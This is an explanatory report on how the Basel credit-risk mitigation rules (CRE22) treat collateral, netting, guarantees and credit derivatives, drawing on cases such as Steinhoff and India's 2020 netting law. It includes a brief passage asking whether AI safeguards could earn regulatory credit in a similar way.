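# How the Basel rules recognise and discount credit-risk mitigants, and whether they could serve as templates for AI safeguards

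## Bank capital requirements and where risk mitigation enters

Credit risk mitigation is the use of collateral, guarantees, credit derivatives and netting agreements to limit what a bank loses when a borrower fails to pay. Under the Basel framework, the international standards for bank regulation, a bank may hold less capital against a loan that has such protection. The reduction is often smaller than the protection's face value would suggest, because collateral can fall in price and a guarantee can run out before the loan does. Much of the rulebook on the subject therefore covers which kinds of protection count and how much of their value a bank may use.

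### How a loan becomes a capital requirement

*Bank regulation and supervision* (Esho, Farag and Reynolds, 2025), a lecture from the secretariat of the Basel Committee, defines capital as funding that bears losses before a bank's depositors and other lenders do. Its main form is common equity, which is what the bank owns minus what it owes, not cash in a vault. If a borrower defaults and the bank writes off the loan, the bank's assets and equity shrink by the same amount, while depositors are still owed the full value of their deposits. Banks expect some loans to go bad every year and cover those average losses with accounting provisions, while capital covers losses beyond the average.

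The capital a loan requires depends on its exposure and its risk weight. The exposure is the amount the bank could lose if the counterparty, the party that owes it money, fails to pay. The risk weight is a percentage that reflects how risky the counterparty is. Under the chapter on individual exposures (CRE20) in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach*, multiplying the two gives the loan's risk-weighted assets. A bank's capital must be at least 8% of its total risk-weighted assets.

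Take a loan of EUR 100 million, with four years left to run, to a company with a risk weight of 100%:

- Risk-weighted assets: EUR 100 million × 100% = EUR 100 million
- Minimum capital: EUR 100 million × 8% = EUR 8 million

At least EUR 4.5 million of the 8 million must be common equity, and at least 6 million must be "Tier 1" capital, which is common equity plus certain hybrids of debt and shares. Buffers are added to this minimum. The standard one, the capital conservation buffer, would add another EUR 2.5 million of common equity, but the worked examples on this loan use only the 8% minimum. The 8% figure was not derived from a theorem. Esho and colleagues consider calibration as much art as science, and the estimates of the best level that they collect range from common equity of 10% of risk-weighted assets to Tier 1 capital of around 20%.

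Risk weights come from either the standardised approach or the internal ratings-based approach. In the first, the Committee prescribes the weights, using external credit ratings where national law allows. The weight is 0% for a government rated AA– or better, 20% for a bank with the same rating, and 150% for either if its rating is below B–. In the second, a bank uses its own rating systems, with its supervisor's explicit approval.

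Some mitigants reduce the exposure, and others replace the company's risk weight with a lower one. Suppose a bank with a 20% risk weight guarantees the whole EUR 100 million loan on terms that satisfy every condition. Risk-weighted assets fall to EUR 20 million and minimum capital to EUR 1.6 million, so the EUR 8 million that supported one such loan could now, on this measure, support five. If the guarantees proved worthless, the lender would have EUR 500 million of loans at a 100% risk weight and only a fifth of the required capital. The leverage ratio, a separate requirement, puts some limit on this because it ignores risk weights and requires Tier 1 capital of 3% of exposure, or EUR 15 million for the five loans.

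### The four kinds of mitigant

Collateral is cash, securities or other assets that the counterparty, or someone acting for it, puts up against the debt and that the bank may keep or sell after a default. Banks can choose between two ways of counting financial collateral. Under the simple approach, the collateral's risk weight replaces the counterparty's on the covered part of the loan, generally with a floor of 20%. Under the comprehensive approach, the bank marks down the collateral's value for possible price swings, then subtracts the reduced value from the exposure.

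A netting agreement lets a bank subtract what it owes a customer from what the customer owes it. If the company in the example had EUR 10 million on deposit with its lender and the netting agreement met the conditions, the lender could calculate capital on a net exposure of EUR 90 million.

With a guarantee, a third party promises to pay if the debtor does not. A credit derivative is a contract in which the bank pays a fee and the seller compensates it if a defined event occurs, such as the debtor's default. The guarantor or seller is called the protection provider. Both arrangements work by substitution, meaning that the protected part of the exposure takes the provider's risk weight and the rest keeps the debtor's. The protection therefore reduces the bank's capital requirement only if the provider has a lower risk weight than the debtor.

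Regulators also distinguish funded from unfunded protection. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *The Standardised Approach to Credit Risk* (2001) describes funded protection, such as collateral, as an instrument that is transferable, readily marketable and easy to value. Guarantees and most credit derivatives are unfunded, since the bank holds a promise and no asset. A bond held as collateral can fall in price, whereas a guarantee has no market price but depends on the guarantor's ability to pay. One exception among credit derivatives is the credit-linked note, which a bank sells to investors for cash and need not repay in full if the debtor defaults. Because the bank already has the money, the current rules treat a cash-funded note of this kind as cash collateral if the bank itself issued it.

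### From all-or-nothing to partial credit

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany. Its first capital standard, the Basel Capital Accord of July 1988, introduced the 8% ratio, which banks had to meet by the end of 1992. The Accord recognised only the highest-quality collateral and guarantees as mitigants.

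In January 2001 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision proposed to give up what it called the "all-or-nothing approach". By then, more firms were selling credit protection, and credit derivatives let a bank keep a loan on its books while passing the risk to someone else. The Committee wanted capital requirements to reflect the economic effect of such arrangements, and it wanted banks to have better incentives to manage credit risk. But it was also wary, because the near-collapse in 1998 of Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily indebted hedge fund, had shown that a lender can be at risk even with collateral for the full amount.

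The list of acceptable collateral shows this wariness. In June 1999 the Committee suggested admitting any financial asset with a lower risk weight than the exposure it secured. Its draft eighteen months later admitted only assets that a bank can revalue reliably and whose value is relatively stable, though the list was still much longer than that of 1988. The draft also added a charge, the w factor, for the risk that protection proves worthless, but the Committee dropped it later that year.

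Partial recognition became part of the final framework of June 2004, usually called Basel II. Basel II had three pillars: minimum capital requirements, review by supervisors (Pillar 2) and public disclosure. The financial crisis of 2007–09 led to Basel III, which the Committee published in stages and completed in December 2017. By then, as Esho and colleagues recount, many people had lost faith in the risk-weighted ratios banks reported. In response, the 2017 package revised the standardised approaches and limited how far a bank's own models can reduce its requirement.

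### Who applies the rules, and from when

The Basel Committee's members are 45 central banks and supervisory authorities from 28 jurisdictions. They agree on the standards, but the standards bind a bank only once its jurisdiction has put them into law, and national or regional supervisors enforce them. The timing and content of the rules therefore differ between jurisdictions.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, enforces the Basel standards in the United Kingdom. Its *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) sets out the final rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, except for the internal-model rules for market risk, which follow a year later. The authority had delayed the start date by a year, partly because it was unclear when other major jurisdictions would adopt the standards and partly out of concern for competitiveness and growth. The European Union already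 applies its version through an amended Capital Requirements Regulation.

The United States is further behind. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency published a joint proposal in 2023, met heavy opposition and started again. The new drafts are among the papers for the Federal Reserve Board's *Open Board Meeting on March 19, 2026* (2026). According to the law firm Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), the agencies rescinded the 2023 version, took comments on the new drafts until 18 June and proposed no effective date. They started from existing American rules and adopted Basel treatments only where they saw an improvement.

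The American rules were still not final in the first week of December 2026. Reuters reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). An investor newsletter gives the date of the vote as 10 December, citing the Federal Reserve's notice of the meeting (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

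The Basel text on credit-risk mitigation is a separate chapter, CRE22, of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach*. One version has been in force since 1 January 2023. The latest version takes effect on 1 November 2028 and includes an October 2025 technical amendment on hedging counterparty credit risk. References to CRE22 below are to the latest version.

### Ground rules for every mitigant

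CRE22 applies to banking-book exposures (broadly, the loans and other assets that a bank holds and does not trade) for which the bank uses the standardised approach. Before the detailed conditions, it sets out a few rules that apply to collateral, netting, guarantees and credit derivatives alike.

A mitigant never raises the capital requirement. If a guarantor with a 150% risk weight stood behind the EUR 100 million loan, the bank would still hold EUR 8 million. In the 2001 draft this was a "general rule" for collateral; the present text extends it to every technique and drops the qualifier. The rule seems to limit only the formula, not the supervisor's judgement. Mitigants can bring new risks, which the Committee calls residual risks. For example, a contract may not be enforceable in court, or collateral may be hard to sell. If a bank controls these risks badly, its supervisor may impose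 additional capital under Pillar 2.

A bank also may not count the same protection twice. Suppose it holds a company's bond that the parent company has guaranteed, and a rating agency has already given the bond a higher rating because of the guarantee. The bank can use the lower risk weight that comes with the rating, but it cannot also substitute the parent's risk weight. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision clarified in 2001 that the ban covers only what the rating already reflects, so a bank could still get capital relief for a further mitigant that the agency had not considered. CRE22 also excludes "principal-only" ratings, which assess whether a lender will get back the sum lent but not the interest.

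A bank gets no capital relief for any mitigant, however sound, unless it also meets the Committee's disclosure standard, DIS40.

Where several mitigants cover one exposure, the bank must split the exposure and calculate risk-weighted assets for each part separately, so strong protection on one part of a loan cannot make up for weak protection on another. Suppose the company has pledged government bonds against EUR 30 million of its loan, and a guarantor has promised to cover another EUR 50 million. The bank makes one calculation for each of these parts and a third for the remaining EUR 20 million, which is unprotected. That last part keeps its 100% risk weight and needs EUR 1.6 million of capital. The bank must also split the exposure when a single provider's protection ends on different dates. If the guarantee covered EUR 20 million for two years and EUR 30 million for four years, the bank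 would treat it as two guarantees.

### The similar question for AI regulators

Some AI laws attach extra duties to a model through designation, a legal classification often based on the computing power used in training. That measure doesn't account for safeguards, just as the loan's EUR 100 million face value doesn't account for a guarantee. Regulators have to decide whether the safeguards developers add, such as output filters, trained refusals and limits on access, should reduce the duties triggered by capability or training compute. If safeguards never reduce these duties, a developer gains no regulatory benefit from building a better filter. But a regulator that gives credit for safeguards is relying on protection that may fail under attack, so it needs a way to judge how much credit to give.

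## Checking that collateral and netting agreements qualify

A bank checks whether a mitigant qualifies before calculating how much it reduces the capital requirement. Suppose the company that owes EUR 100 million pledges government bonds worth EUR 30 million. The bank calculates a reduction only if the pledge meets every condition. If the pledge fails even one, for example because it cannot be enforced in one relevant country, the bank treats the loan as unsecured and holds the full EUR 8 million of capital.

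### Legal certainty

The bank must first check the documents. Under CRE22, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision allows capital relief only if they bind all parties and are legally enforceable in all relevant jurisdictions. The bank must have done enough legal review to verify this and have a "well-founded legal basis" for its conclusion, and it must repeat the review as often as necessary to make sure that the documents remain enforceable. These requirements apply to collateral, netting agreements, guarantees and credit derivatives, though the last two have further conditions of their own.

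One loan may involve the laws of several countries. For example, a German bank might lend to an Italian company under an English-law contract, with the pledged bonds held by a custodian in Luxembourg. Even if an English court would uphold the contract, an Italian court would probably handle the company's insolvency, and Luxembourg law may determine the bank's claim on the bonds. The bank has to be satisfied that it can enforce its rights to the collateral in all three jurisdictions.

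The January 2001 draft from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision required a bank to obtain legal opinions confirming that its collateral arrangements were enforceable, and to update those opinions at suitable intervals, "e.g. annually". The current text mentions neither legal opinions nor an interval. Under the Basel rules, a bank could therefore rely on a review by its own lawyers and decide when to repeat it, subject to its supervisor's view.

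European law is stricter. Article 194 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, in the part headed *Capital Requirements* (2022), requires a bank to show its supervisor, on request, the latest "independent, written and reasoned legal opinion" on which it relied. The United Kingdom kept this provision after leaving the European Union, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has added the requirement to its own rulebook. *Credit risk mitigation and legal opinions*, a note by the law firm Fieldfisher, cites the European Banking Authority's position that protection can be eligible only once the bank has met the enforceability condition.

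A legal opinion is only a lawyer's reasoned prediction of what a court would do. The 2001 draft allowed for this uncertainty by adding the w factor on top of the legal checks, partly because courts had not yet tested some of the documents. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body for the derivatives market, objected. According to GlobalCapital's *Credit Derivatives & Synthetic Securitizations Under The Basel Proposal*, it called the factor a "legal charge" that contradicted the industry's efforts to make its documents enforceable.

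### Operational checks

A bank with an enforceable right can still lose money if it cannot use that right quickly. CRE22 therefore requires the bank to be able to sell the collateral, or take legal possession of it, promptly when the counterparty defaults or becomes insolvent. If a custodian holds the collateral, the bank needs the same right when the custodian fails.

The bank must also take every step the applicable law requires to secure its claim, such as entering the pledge in a register. In many legal systems, an unregistered pledge may not hold against the debtor's other creditors. In the example, the bank might then have to share the EUR 30 million of bonds with those creditors.

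A loan contract may require written notice and a grace period before the lender can declare a default. CRE22 requires banks to have clear and robust procedures to ensure that they observe such conditions and can still liquidate the collateral promptly. The 2001 draft justified this on the grounds that a bank may be unable to establish title to the collateral it relies on, which would leave it fully exposed to the debtor.

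For derivatives and securities financing, where the parties call for more collateral as prices move, the bank must devote enough resources to running its margin agreements. The Committee measures this by the timeliness and accuracy of the bank's outgoing margin calls and by how fast it responds to incoming ones. The bank also needs policies for monitoring:

- the volatility and liquidity of the securities that the parties exchange
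- concentration in particular types of collateral
- the reuse of collateral, since a bank that has passed on securities it received may run short when it has to return them
- the rights it gives up over collateral that it has posted to others

Finally, if a custodian holds the collateral, the bank must take reasonable steps to ensure that the custodian keeps it separate from its own assets. Otherwise the custodian's creditors might claim it.

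The 2001 draft described good practice at greater length than the current chapter, CRE22. Under the draft, credit managers were to keep assessing the borrower's own finances even when the loan had collateral, and the bank's systems were to track where each posted security was. It also recommended stress tests of how the bank's collateral arrangements would behave in unusual markets. CRE22 reduces most of this to a list of headings under the control of residual risks. The consequence of failure is also less absolute in CRE22, because the supervisor can use Pillar 2 instead of disallowing the collateral altogether.

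### Independence from the debtor

Collateral has to keep its value when the debtor defaults. CRE22 therefore bars a "material positive correlation" between the counterparty's credit quality and the mitigant. If the company in the example pledged EUR 30 million of its own bonds, whatever stopped it repaying the loan would also sharply reduce the bonds' value, and the bank would just have a second claim on the same failed company. For this reason, the Committee excludes securities issued by the counterparty or any related entity.

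The 2001 draft applied the test only to the value of collateral. The current text applies it to every kind of mitigant and to the residual risks that a mitigant brings. Neither version sets a numerical threshold for "material", so, apart from the excluded securities, the test depends on the bank's judgement.

The case of Steinhoff, a South African retailer, shows why the test must cover more than securities issued by the debtor. In September 2016 a group of banks lent EUR 1.6 billion to Steinhoff's chairman, Christo Wiese, against 628 million of the company's shares, then worth EUR 3.2 billion, according to Euromoney's *Will Steinhoff margin loan fall-out mark end of easy money?* This was a margin loan, so the banks could demand more collateral if the share price fell.

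On 5 December 2017 Steinhoff announced that it had found accounting irregularities, and its shares lost about 90% of their value that month. At a tenth of their original value, the pledged shares would have covered only EUR 320 million of the loan. Four large American banks reported losing more than $1 billion on margin loans and other debt connected with the company, according to Accounting Today's *U.S. banks have lost more than $1B on Steinhoff loans*. Citigroup's share was about $370 million.

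Bankers call this wrong-way risk. In BusinessLIVE's *Beware margin loans and collar trades, that way Steinhoff lies* (2018), bank executives define it as a link so close between the borrower's financial health and the pledged shares that both decline together, and cite Steinhoff as an example. A haircut would not have solved the problem. Under the current Basel table, banks take 30% off the value of listed shares outside the main indices, the largest standard haircut for shares. That would have left Wiese's collateral at EUR 2.24 billion, still more than the loan, so a bank that accepted the shares as eligible could have calculated a capital requirement of zero.

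### A supervisor finds banks applying the test differently

In January 2019 the PRA's consultation paper, *Credit risk mitigation* (2019), reported "some variability" in how firms interpreted and applied the European version of the independence test. The policy statement that followed in July, also titled *Credit risk mitigation* (2019), added that these differences might have left some firms with too little capital for the risk. The wording is cautious, but the PRA had seen how the firms calculated their capital.

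Much of the difficulty lay in non-recourse loans, where the lender can claim only the collateral. The borrower is often a special-purpose company that owns little except the pledged shares, and a fall in their price may itself cause the default.

The PRA decided that correlation matters here, although some bankers thought it irrelevant because the lender had never relied on the borrower. The PRA compares each collateral asset with the total value of everything the lender can legally claim, and if the two are materially correlated, the asset is ineligible. When the only collateral is one company's shares, the asset and the total are the same, so the loan counts as unsecured however many shares the borrower has pledged.

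A diversified pool of collateral can qualify. A bank may treat an index instrument as a collection of the shares in the index, and a legally enforceable guarantee from a third party adds that party's assets to the total. Under the PRA's updated guidance, *Credit risk mitigation* (2024), an expectation that a special-purpose company's sponsor will step in does not count.

For ordinary loans, the PRA tells banks to consider legal connections, whether one party's business depends on the other's, and whether the debtor and the issuer of the collateral are in the same country. Banks should consider these characteristics both individually and together. After one respondent raised the point, the PRA clarified that a shared country does not by itself make the correlation material. The trade association UK Finance supported the general approach.

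European law also makes an exception that is not in the Basel text on independence. A bank may post its own covered bonds as collateral in a repurchase transaction, provided that they too show no material positive correlation with the bank's credit quality. Covered bonds are bank bonds backed by a pool of loans on which the bondholders have a prior claim.

### What the industry objected to

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and other wholesale-market firms, called the treatment of non-recourse loans "unduly conservative" in its *Consultation response PRA CP1/19 Credit risk mitigation* (2019). For example, at a 100% risk weight, a bank needs EUR 8 million of capital for a EUR 100 million non-recourse loan, whether the loan is secured on EUR 110 million or EUR 300 million of a single company's shares.

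AFME argued that lenders already protect themselves on such loans by lending only a small fraction of the shares' value, demanding cash when the price falls and closing the loan if it drops below a set level. A moderate fall in the share price therefore need not cause a loss, or even weaken the borrower much.

AFME also proposed other ways to set the requirement. One was to treat the loan as if the bank had sold a put option, which gives its holder the right to sell shares at a fixed price. The bank would hold capital against a sudden drop below that price. Another was to base the risk weight on the collateral rather than the borrower. AFME said supervisors could use Pillar 2 if neither method captured the risk. It also warned that the British reading went beyond international requirements and would put UK firms at a disadvantage.

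The PRA agreed that extra collateral and margin agreements reduce risk, but replied that they may not prevent a loss when the collateral's price falls fast. Under a margin agreement, the borrower promises further assets, but until those arrive the lender has only the ones it already holds. The Steinhoff loan, which began with collateral worth twice the debt, supports the PRA's view.

The PRA's defence of the flat result is weaker. It accepted that the requirement does not vary with the amount of collateral and attributed this to the relatively simple design of the standard credit-risk rules. It preferred this to letting differences of interpretation drive capital requirements. It also argued that a 100% risk weight already makes some allowance for these borrowers' collateral, because an empty special-purpose company receives the same weight as an ordinary unrated business. Even so, a lender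 on a single-share loan saves no capital by asking for more collateral or stricter margin terms, so it would ask for them only to protect itself.

One respondent told the PRA that the guidance would make the compulsory legal opinion harder to obtain until the PRA's intentions were clearer, temporarily disrupting the UK market in limited-recourse loans. Others asked the PRA to consult again or phase the guidance in. The PRA refused and applied the guidance on the day of publication, pointing out that some firms with a large non-recourse business already calculated their capital in line with it.

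UK Finance's *Chapter 5 Credit Risk Mitigation* (2023) still described the result as highly conservative compared with the economic risk. The PRA's 2024 guidance makes a narrow exception for transactions in which the exposure shrinks automatically as the collateral loses value. Suppose a bank has an exposure of 50 against shares worth 100. If the shares fall to 80 and the contract cuts the exposure to 40, the collateral is still worth twice the exposure and may qualify.

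### Which assets are on the list

Collateral must also be a type of financial asset listed by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. A bank that takes a company's factory or machinery as security gets no credit for it under CRE22, although the PRA expects firms to reflect such collateral in the loan's risk weight where the rules provide for that.

Many of the conditions depend on credit ratings, which run down from AAA. BBB– is the lowest rating that investors regard as "investment grade", and BB– is three steps below it. The Committee gives a second set of conditions for countries that do not allow banks to use external ratings for regulatory purposes. The table shows what is eligible under the simple approach.

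| Collateral | Where the law allows external ratings | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cash on deposit with the lending bank | Eligible | Eligible |
| Gold | Eligible | Eligible |
| Government bonds | BB– or better | Eligible if liquid |
| Bank bonds | BBB– or better; some unrated bonds | Eligible if liquid and the issuing bank is in Grade A |
| Other companies' bonds | BBB– or better | Eligible if liquid and the issuer meets the Basel definition of investment grade |
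| Securitisations | BBB– or better | Eligible if liquid and the risk weight is below 100% |
| Short-term debt | A-3/P-3 or better | Same conditions as for the issuer's other debt |
| Shares and convertible bonds in a main index | Eligible | Eligible |
| Investment funds | Daily public price, and only assets on this list | Same |

A security is "liquid" here if the supervisor is sufficiently confident of its market liquidity. Grade A is the best of three grades that lenders assign to banks when they cannot use a rating. Bonds from public bodies count as government bonds if the national supervisor treats those bodies as part of the government. A fund may also use derivatives, but only to hedge the listed assets it holds.

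The comprehensive approach accepts everything in the table. It also accepts shares and convertible bonds that are outside the main indices but listed on a recognised exchange, and funds that hold them. The list can be longer because this approach applies a haircut to each asset, with a higher one for these shares.

An unrated bank bond can qualify as collateral if it is senior debt, is listed on a recognised exchange, and every rated bond of the same seniority from the same bank is rated at least BBB– or the short-term equivalent. The lender must also have no information suggesting that the bond deserves a lower rating, and the supervisor must be confident of its liquidity. These conditions use the ratings of similar bonds as evidence of the unrated bond's quality. The Committee also allows banks to use a government's rating for bonds that the government issues without a rating of their own.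 The Prudential Regulation Authority clarified in its final rules of January 2026 that a government's rating may also decide whether unrated securities from an unrated central bank are eligible.

The 2001 list was based on two requirements, reliable revaluation and a relatively stable value. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision tied reliable revaluation to liquidity, because a price is unreliable if hardly anyone trades at it. It judged some lower-quality instruments too volatile and too illiquid to qualify.

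Stability can't have been the deciding requirement, though, because the draft admitted gold and shares, whose prices swing widely, but rejected company bonds rated just below BBB–. Gold and the shares in a main index trade constantly, so a bank can usually see their price and sell at it, and a haircut can then allow for the swings. Liquidity probably also explains the lower minimum rating for government debt, which the draft described as generally easier to sell than bank or company debt.

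The two main rating cut-offs are the same today as in the 2001 draft, but the rules now also ban resecuritisations as collateral, whatever their rating. A securitisation is a security backed by a pool of loans or similar assets, and a resecuritisation is backed at least partly by other securitisations. To value a resecuritisation, a bank has to work through two or more layers of claims to reach the original borrowers, which makes the requirement of reliable revaluation hard to meet.

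### Conditions for netting

Netting needs no list of assets, because the bank's protection is its own debt to the counterparty. For the company with EUR 10 million on deposit, netting cuts the lender's requirement from EUR 8 million to 7.2 million. CRE22 sets four conditions for netting loans against deposits:

1. The bank has a well-founded legal basis for concluding that the agreement is enforceable in each relevant jurisdiction, even if the counterparty is insolvent.
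2. It can determine at any time which loans and deposits the agreement covers.
3. It monitors and controls its roll-off risk, which is the risk that the deposit leaves before the borrower has repaid the loan.
4. It monitors and controls the exposure on a net basis.

The fourth condition stops a bank from calculating its capital requirement on the net figure while managing the loan and the deposit separately.

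Two firms that trade daily may have hundreds of repo-style transactions open, and a master netting agreement brings them under one contract. If one firm defaults, including through insolvency, the other must have the right to terminate all the transactions promptly. The agreement must combine the gains, losses and value of any collateral into a single amount that one firm owes the other. It must also allow the prompt sale or set-off of collateral, and all these rights must be enforceable in each relevant jurisdiction.

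A bank that wants to net transactions in its banking book against others in its trading book must also value all of them daily, and the collateral must be of a type that is eligible in the banking book. A bank may choose to ignore a master agreement and calculate capital for each transaction separately.

### India's netting law

Netting agreements are most likely to fail when a counterparty becomes insolvent. A liquidator who can choose among contracts can demand payment on those that favour the failed firm and leave the other party to claim what it is owed on the rest as an ordinary creditor. Suppose a bank has gained 60 on one derivative with the failed firm and lost 50 on another. With enforceable netting, the bank is owed 10, but without it, the bank may have to pay the 50 in full and recover only part of the 60.

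Until 2021, Indian banks had to hold capital on the gross value of every derivative contract that stood in their favour. They had asked the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank and banking supervisor, to let them net these contracts. The RBI refused in its October 2010 circular, *Prudential Norms for Off-Balance Sheet Exposures of Banks*, because the legal position was "not unambiguously clear". It did not offer a reduced credit to reflect the chance that a court would uphold netting.

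Parliament resolved the doubt ten years later. Its lower house passed a netting bill on 20 September 2020 and its upper house three days later, and the law came into force on 1 October, according to ISDA's letter to the RBI (2020). *The Bilateral Netting of Qualified Financial Contracts Act, 2020* (Parliament of India, 2020) makes netting enforceable for the contracts it covers and overrides other laws.

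The RBI took another six months to amend its capital rules. On 9 March 2021 it designated derivatives and repo transactions as contracts covered by the Act. On 30 March, the circular *Bilateral Netting of Qualified Financial Contracts* (2021) amended the capital rules with immediate effect. The derivative calculations belong to a different Basel chapter from CRE22, but both chapters require legal enforceability.

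Before the law took effect, the RBI estimated that netting could have saved 31 major banks about INR 22.58 billion of regulatory capital in the financial year 2017–18, according to a government economic survey cited in Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *The Bilateral Netting of Qualified Financial Contracts Bill* (2020). This hypothetical one-year figure doesn't measure how much capital the law later released. BQ Prime's *Economic Survey 2020 bilateral netting to help release bank capital* adds that the survey forecast lower hedging costs, and that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and several other countries already had legal provisions for netting.

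The legal check continued even after India passed a clear statute. In *Netting Success in India* (2020), ISDA announced that it would seek an updated legal opinion to confirm that netting was enforceable under the new Act. By then it had published opinions on more than 70 countries. Shared opinions spread the cost of legal review, since each bank would otherwise have to commission its own for every country in which it trades.

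Legislation can also make netting ineligible. After the financial crisis, many countries gave their authorities the power to "bail in" a failing bank, which means writing down its debts or converting them into shares. Suppose the lender in the example failed, and the authority could write off the company's EUR 10 million deposit without first setting it against the loan. The company would still owe EUR 100 million, with no deposit left to net. The PRA therefore does not accept netting where the authority can bail in the gross debt. If the authority can bail in only the net amount, the agreement remains eligible.

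## Checking guarantees and credit derivatives and calculating their effect

A guarantee or credit derivative is only a promise, so most of the checks concern what the contract obliges the protection provider to do. The legal checks and the independence test used for collateral also apply. In CRE22, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision adds five tests of the contract's terms. A bank gets no capital relief from a contract that fails any of them, however creditworthy the provider is.

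### Five tests of the contract

The bank must have a direct claim on the protection provider. Suppose a borrower's parent company writes to the bank, promising to give the borrower enough money to meet its debts. If the parent breaks this promise, the bank might sue for damages, but the parent does not owe it the unpaid loan, so the letter does not meet this requirement.

The Committee relaxes this requirement when a government backs another guarantor. If a public export agency guarantees a loan and the government counter-guarantees the agency, the bank may treat the government as the guarantor. The counter-guarantee must cover all the credit risk in the exposure, and the supervisor must accept that the cover is robust. There must also be no historical evidence that it works less well than a direct government guarantee. This is one of the few places in CRE22 where a mitigant's track record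 affects its eligibility.

The contract must also refer explicitly to particular exposures or a pool of them, so that the extent of the cover is "clearly defined and incontrovertible". A promise to cover "a reasonable share of the company's borrowings" would not qualify, because the two sides could disagree about the amount.

Protection has to be irrevocable, so a guarantor may not keep the right to withdraw on 90 days' notice. It may withdraw only if the bank stops paying for the protection.

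The provider also may not have a unilateral right to cancel the cover or a right to change the agreed maturity afterwards. The ban on cancellation largely repeats the requirement of irrevocability, but the rules go further by forbidding any increase in the effective cost as the debtor's credit quality worsens. For example, a guarantee of EUR 60 million might carry a fee of 1% a year that rises to 5% if the company's rating falls below BBB–. The annual cost would then jump from EUR 600,000 to EUR 3 million just as default became more likely, and the bank might give up the protection when it most needed it.

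Finally, the protection must be unconditional. If the debtor misses a payment, no clause outside the bank's direct control may free the provider from paying promptly. A guarantee payable only after a court declares the debtor insolvent fails this test, because the bank cannot make the court rule. A requirement to submit a written claim within 30 days should pass, because the bank can meet it on its own.

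European law applies the test of control more widely than Basel does. According to White & Case's *Non-payment insurance*, it bars cancellation and repricing clauses whose fulfilment is outside the bank's direct control. A clause that lets the guarantor cancel if the bank changes the loan's terms without permission therefore seems acceptable in Europe, because the bank controls whether the terms change. But the Basel text, read literally, bars any unilateral right to cancel.

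### How quickly a guarantor must pay

CRE22 does not define "timely". In February 2018 the PRA consulted on a definition for the United Kingdom. Clifford Chance's *PRA consults on interpretation of eligibility criteria for unfunded credit risk mitigation* (2018) reports the regulator's view that the contract should oblige a guarantor to pay "within days" of the debtor's failure to pay, with limited exceptions. The law firm expected that this could significantly affect credit insurance, which later became the subject of a separate dispute.

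UK Finance, the banks' trade association, warned in *Good intentions go awry* of serious unintended consequences if regulators ruled out payment within weeks or months. But the Building Societies Association, whose members mainly use mortgage insurance, told the PRA that it knew of no particular eligibility problems in that area.

The banks had a reasonable case on cost alone. For a bank that pays 4% a year for funding, waiting two months for EUR 60 million costs about EUR 400,000, which is little compared with the sum at stake. But a long wait also gives the guarantor time to look for reasons not to pay, and a bank would find that risk much harder to price.

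The PRA had also proposed that banks consider whether a guarantor would, in practice, try to reduce or escape its liability. At first this was part of the test that cover be "clearly defined and incontrovertible", so a bank could have lost all its relief over a doubt about the guarantor's future behaviour. Clifford Chance's *PRA publishes PS8/19 on eligibility of guarantees as unfunded CRM under CRR* (2019) explains that the final policy moved the question to the bank's own assessment of its capital needs, which supervisors review under Pillar 2. The PRA expects the risk to be greater where a guarantee has vague terms or imposes duties on the bank, such as the duty of disclosure common in credit insurance.

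Extra capital seems the better way to handle the risk that a guarantor will fight a claim, because it can reflect a probability better than a pass-or-fail test can. A lawyer can read a contract and say whether it contains an escape clause, but can't say for certain whether the guarantor will fight. The policy took effect on 13 September 2019, according to the PRA. The current version, the PRA's *Eligibility of guarantees and credit derivatives as unfunded credit protection* (2024), also covers credit derivatives.

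### Further rules for guarantees

After a default, the bank must be able to pursue the guarantor promptly without first taking legal action against the debtor. Otherwise it might have to wait years for the debtor's insolvency proceedings to end. The guarantor may pay everything it owes in one lump sum or take over the debtor's future payments on the covered part of the loan.

The guarantor must also have assumed the obligation explicitly and in writing. A general belief that a government would rescue a large employer does not count as a guarantee, even if it is well founded.

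In principle, the guarantee must cover every payment the debtor is due to make, including interest and margin payments. A guarantee of the principal alone still counts, but the bank treats the other payments as unsecured. If the company owed EUR 2 million of interest on top of its loan, that amount would keep the company's 100% risk weight.

### Further rules for credit derivatives

The only credit derivatives that CRE22 recognises are credit default swaps and total return swaps that protect the bank as well as a guarantee would. A credit default swap pays out after a credit event such as the debtor's bankruptcy. In a total return swap, the bank passes on the loan's income and any change in its value, and receives an agreed rate of interest in return. CRE22 does not recognise a total return swap if the bank records the net payments it receives as income but does not record the loan's fall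 in value, because its accounts would then show the gain without the matching loss.

A guarantee responds to any missed payment that it covers, whereas a derivative responds only to the events listed in the contract. The list must include at least:

- failure to pay, after a grace period close to the loan's own
- bankruptcy, insolvency, a general inability to pay debts or a written admission of it, and similar events
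- a restructuring that forgives or postpones principal, interest or fees and causes the bank to record a credit loss

The derivative may not expire before the end of any grace period that must pass before a missed payment counts as a default. If the company misses a payment on 1 June and has 30 days to make it good, a swap that expires on 10 June would end too early.

Under CRE22, the seller cannot be the only one to decide whether a credit event has occurred, because it saves money if none is declared. The contract must identify who decides, and the buyer must have the right to notify the seller of an event. Under an industry agreement called the Big Bang Protocol, a Determinations Committee decides. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision accepts this because the Determinations Committee is independent of the seller and a buyer can ask it for a ruling.

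The rules also cover settlement. If the seller pays in cash, the bank needs a robust way to estimate the loss, and the contract must set a period for valuing the debt after the credit event. If the bank must transfer the loan to receive payment, the loan agreement must provide that any consent needed for the transfer cannot be unreasonably withheld.

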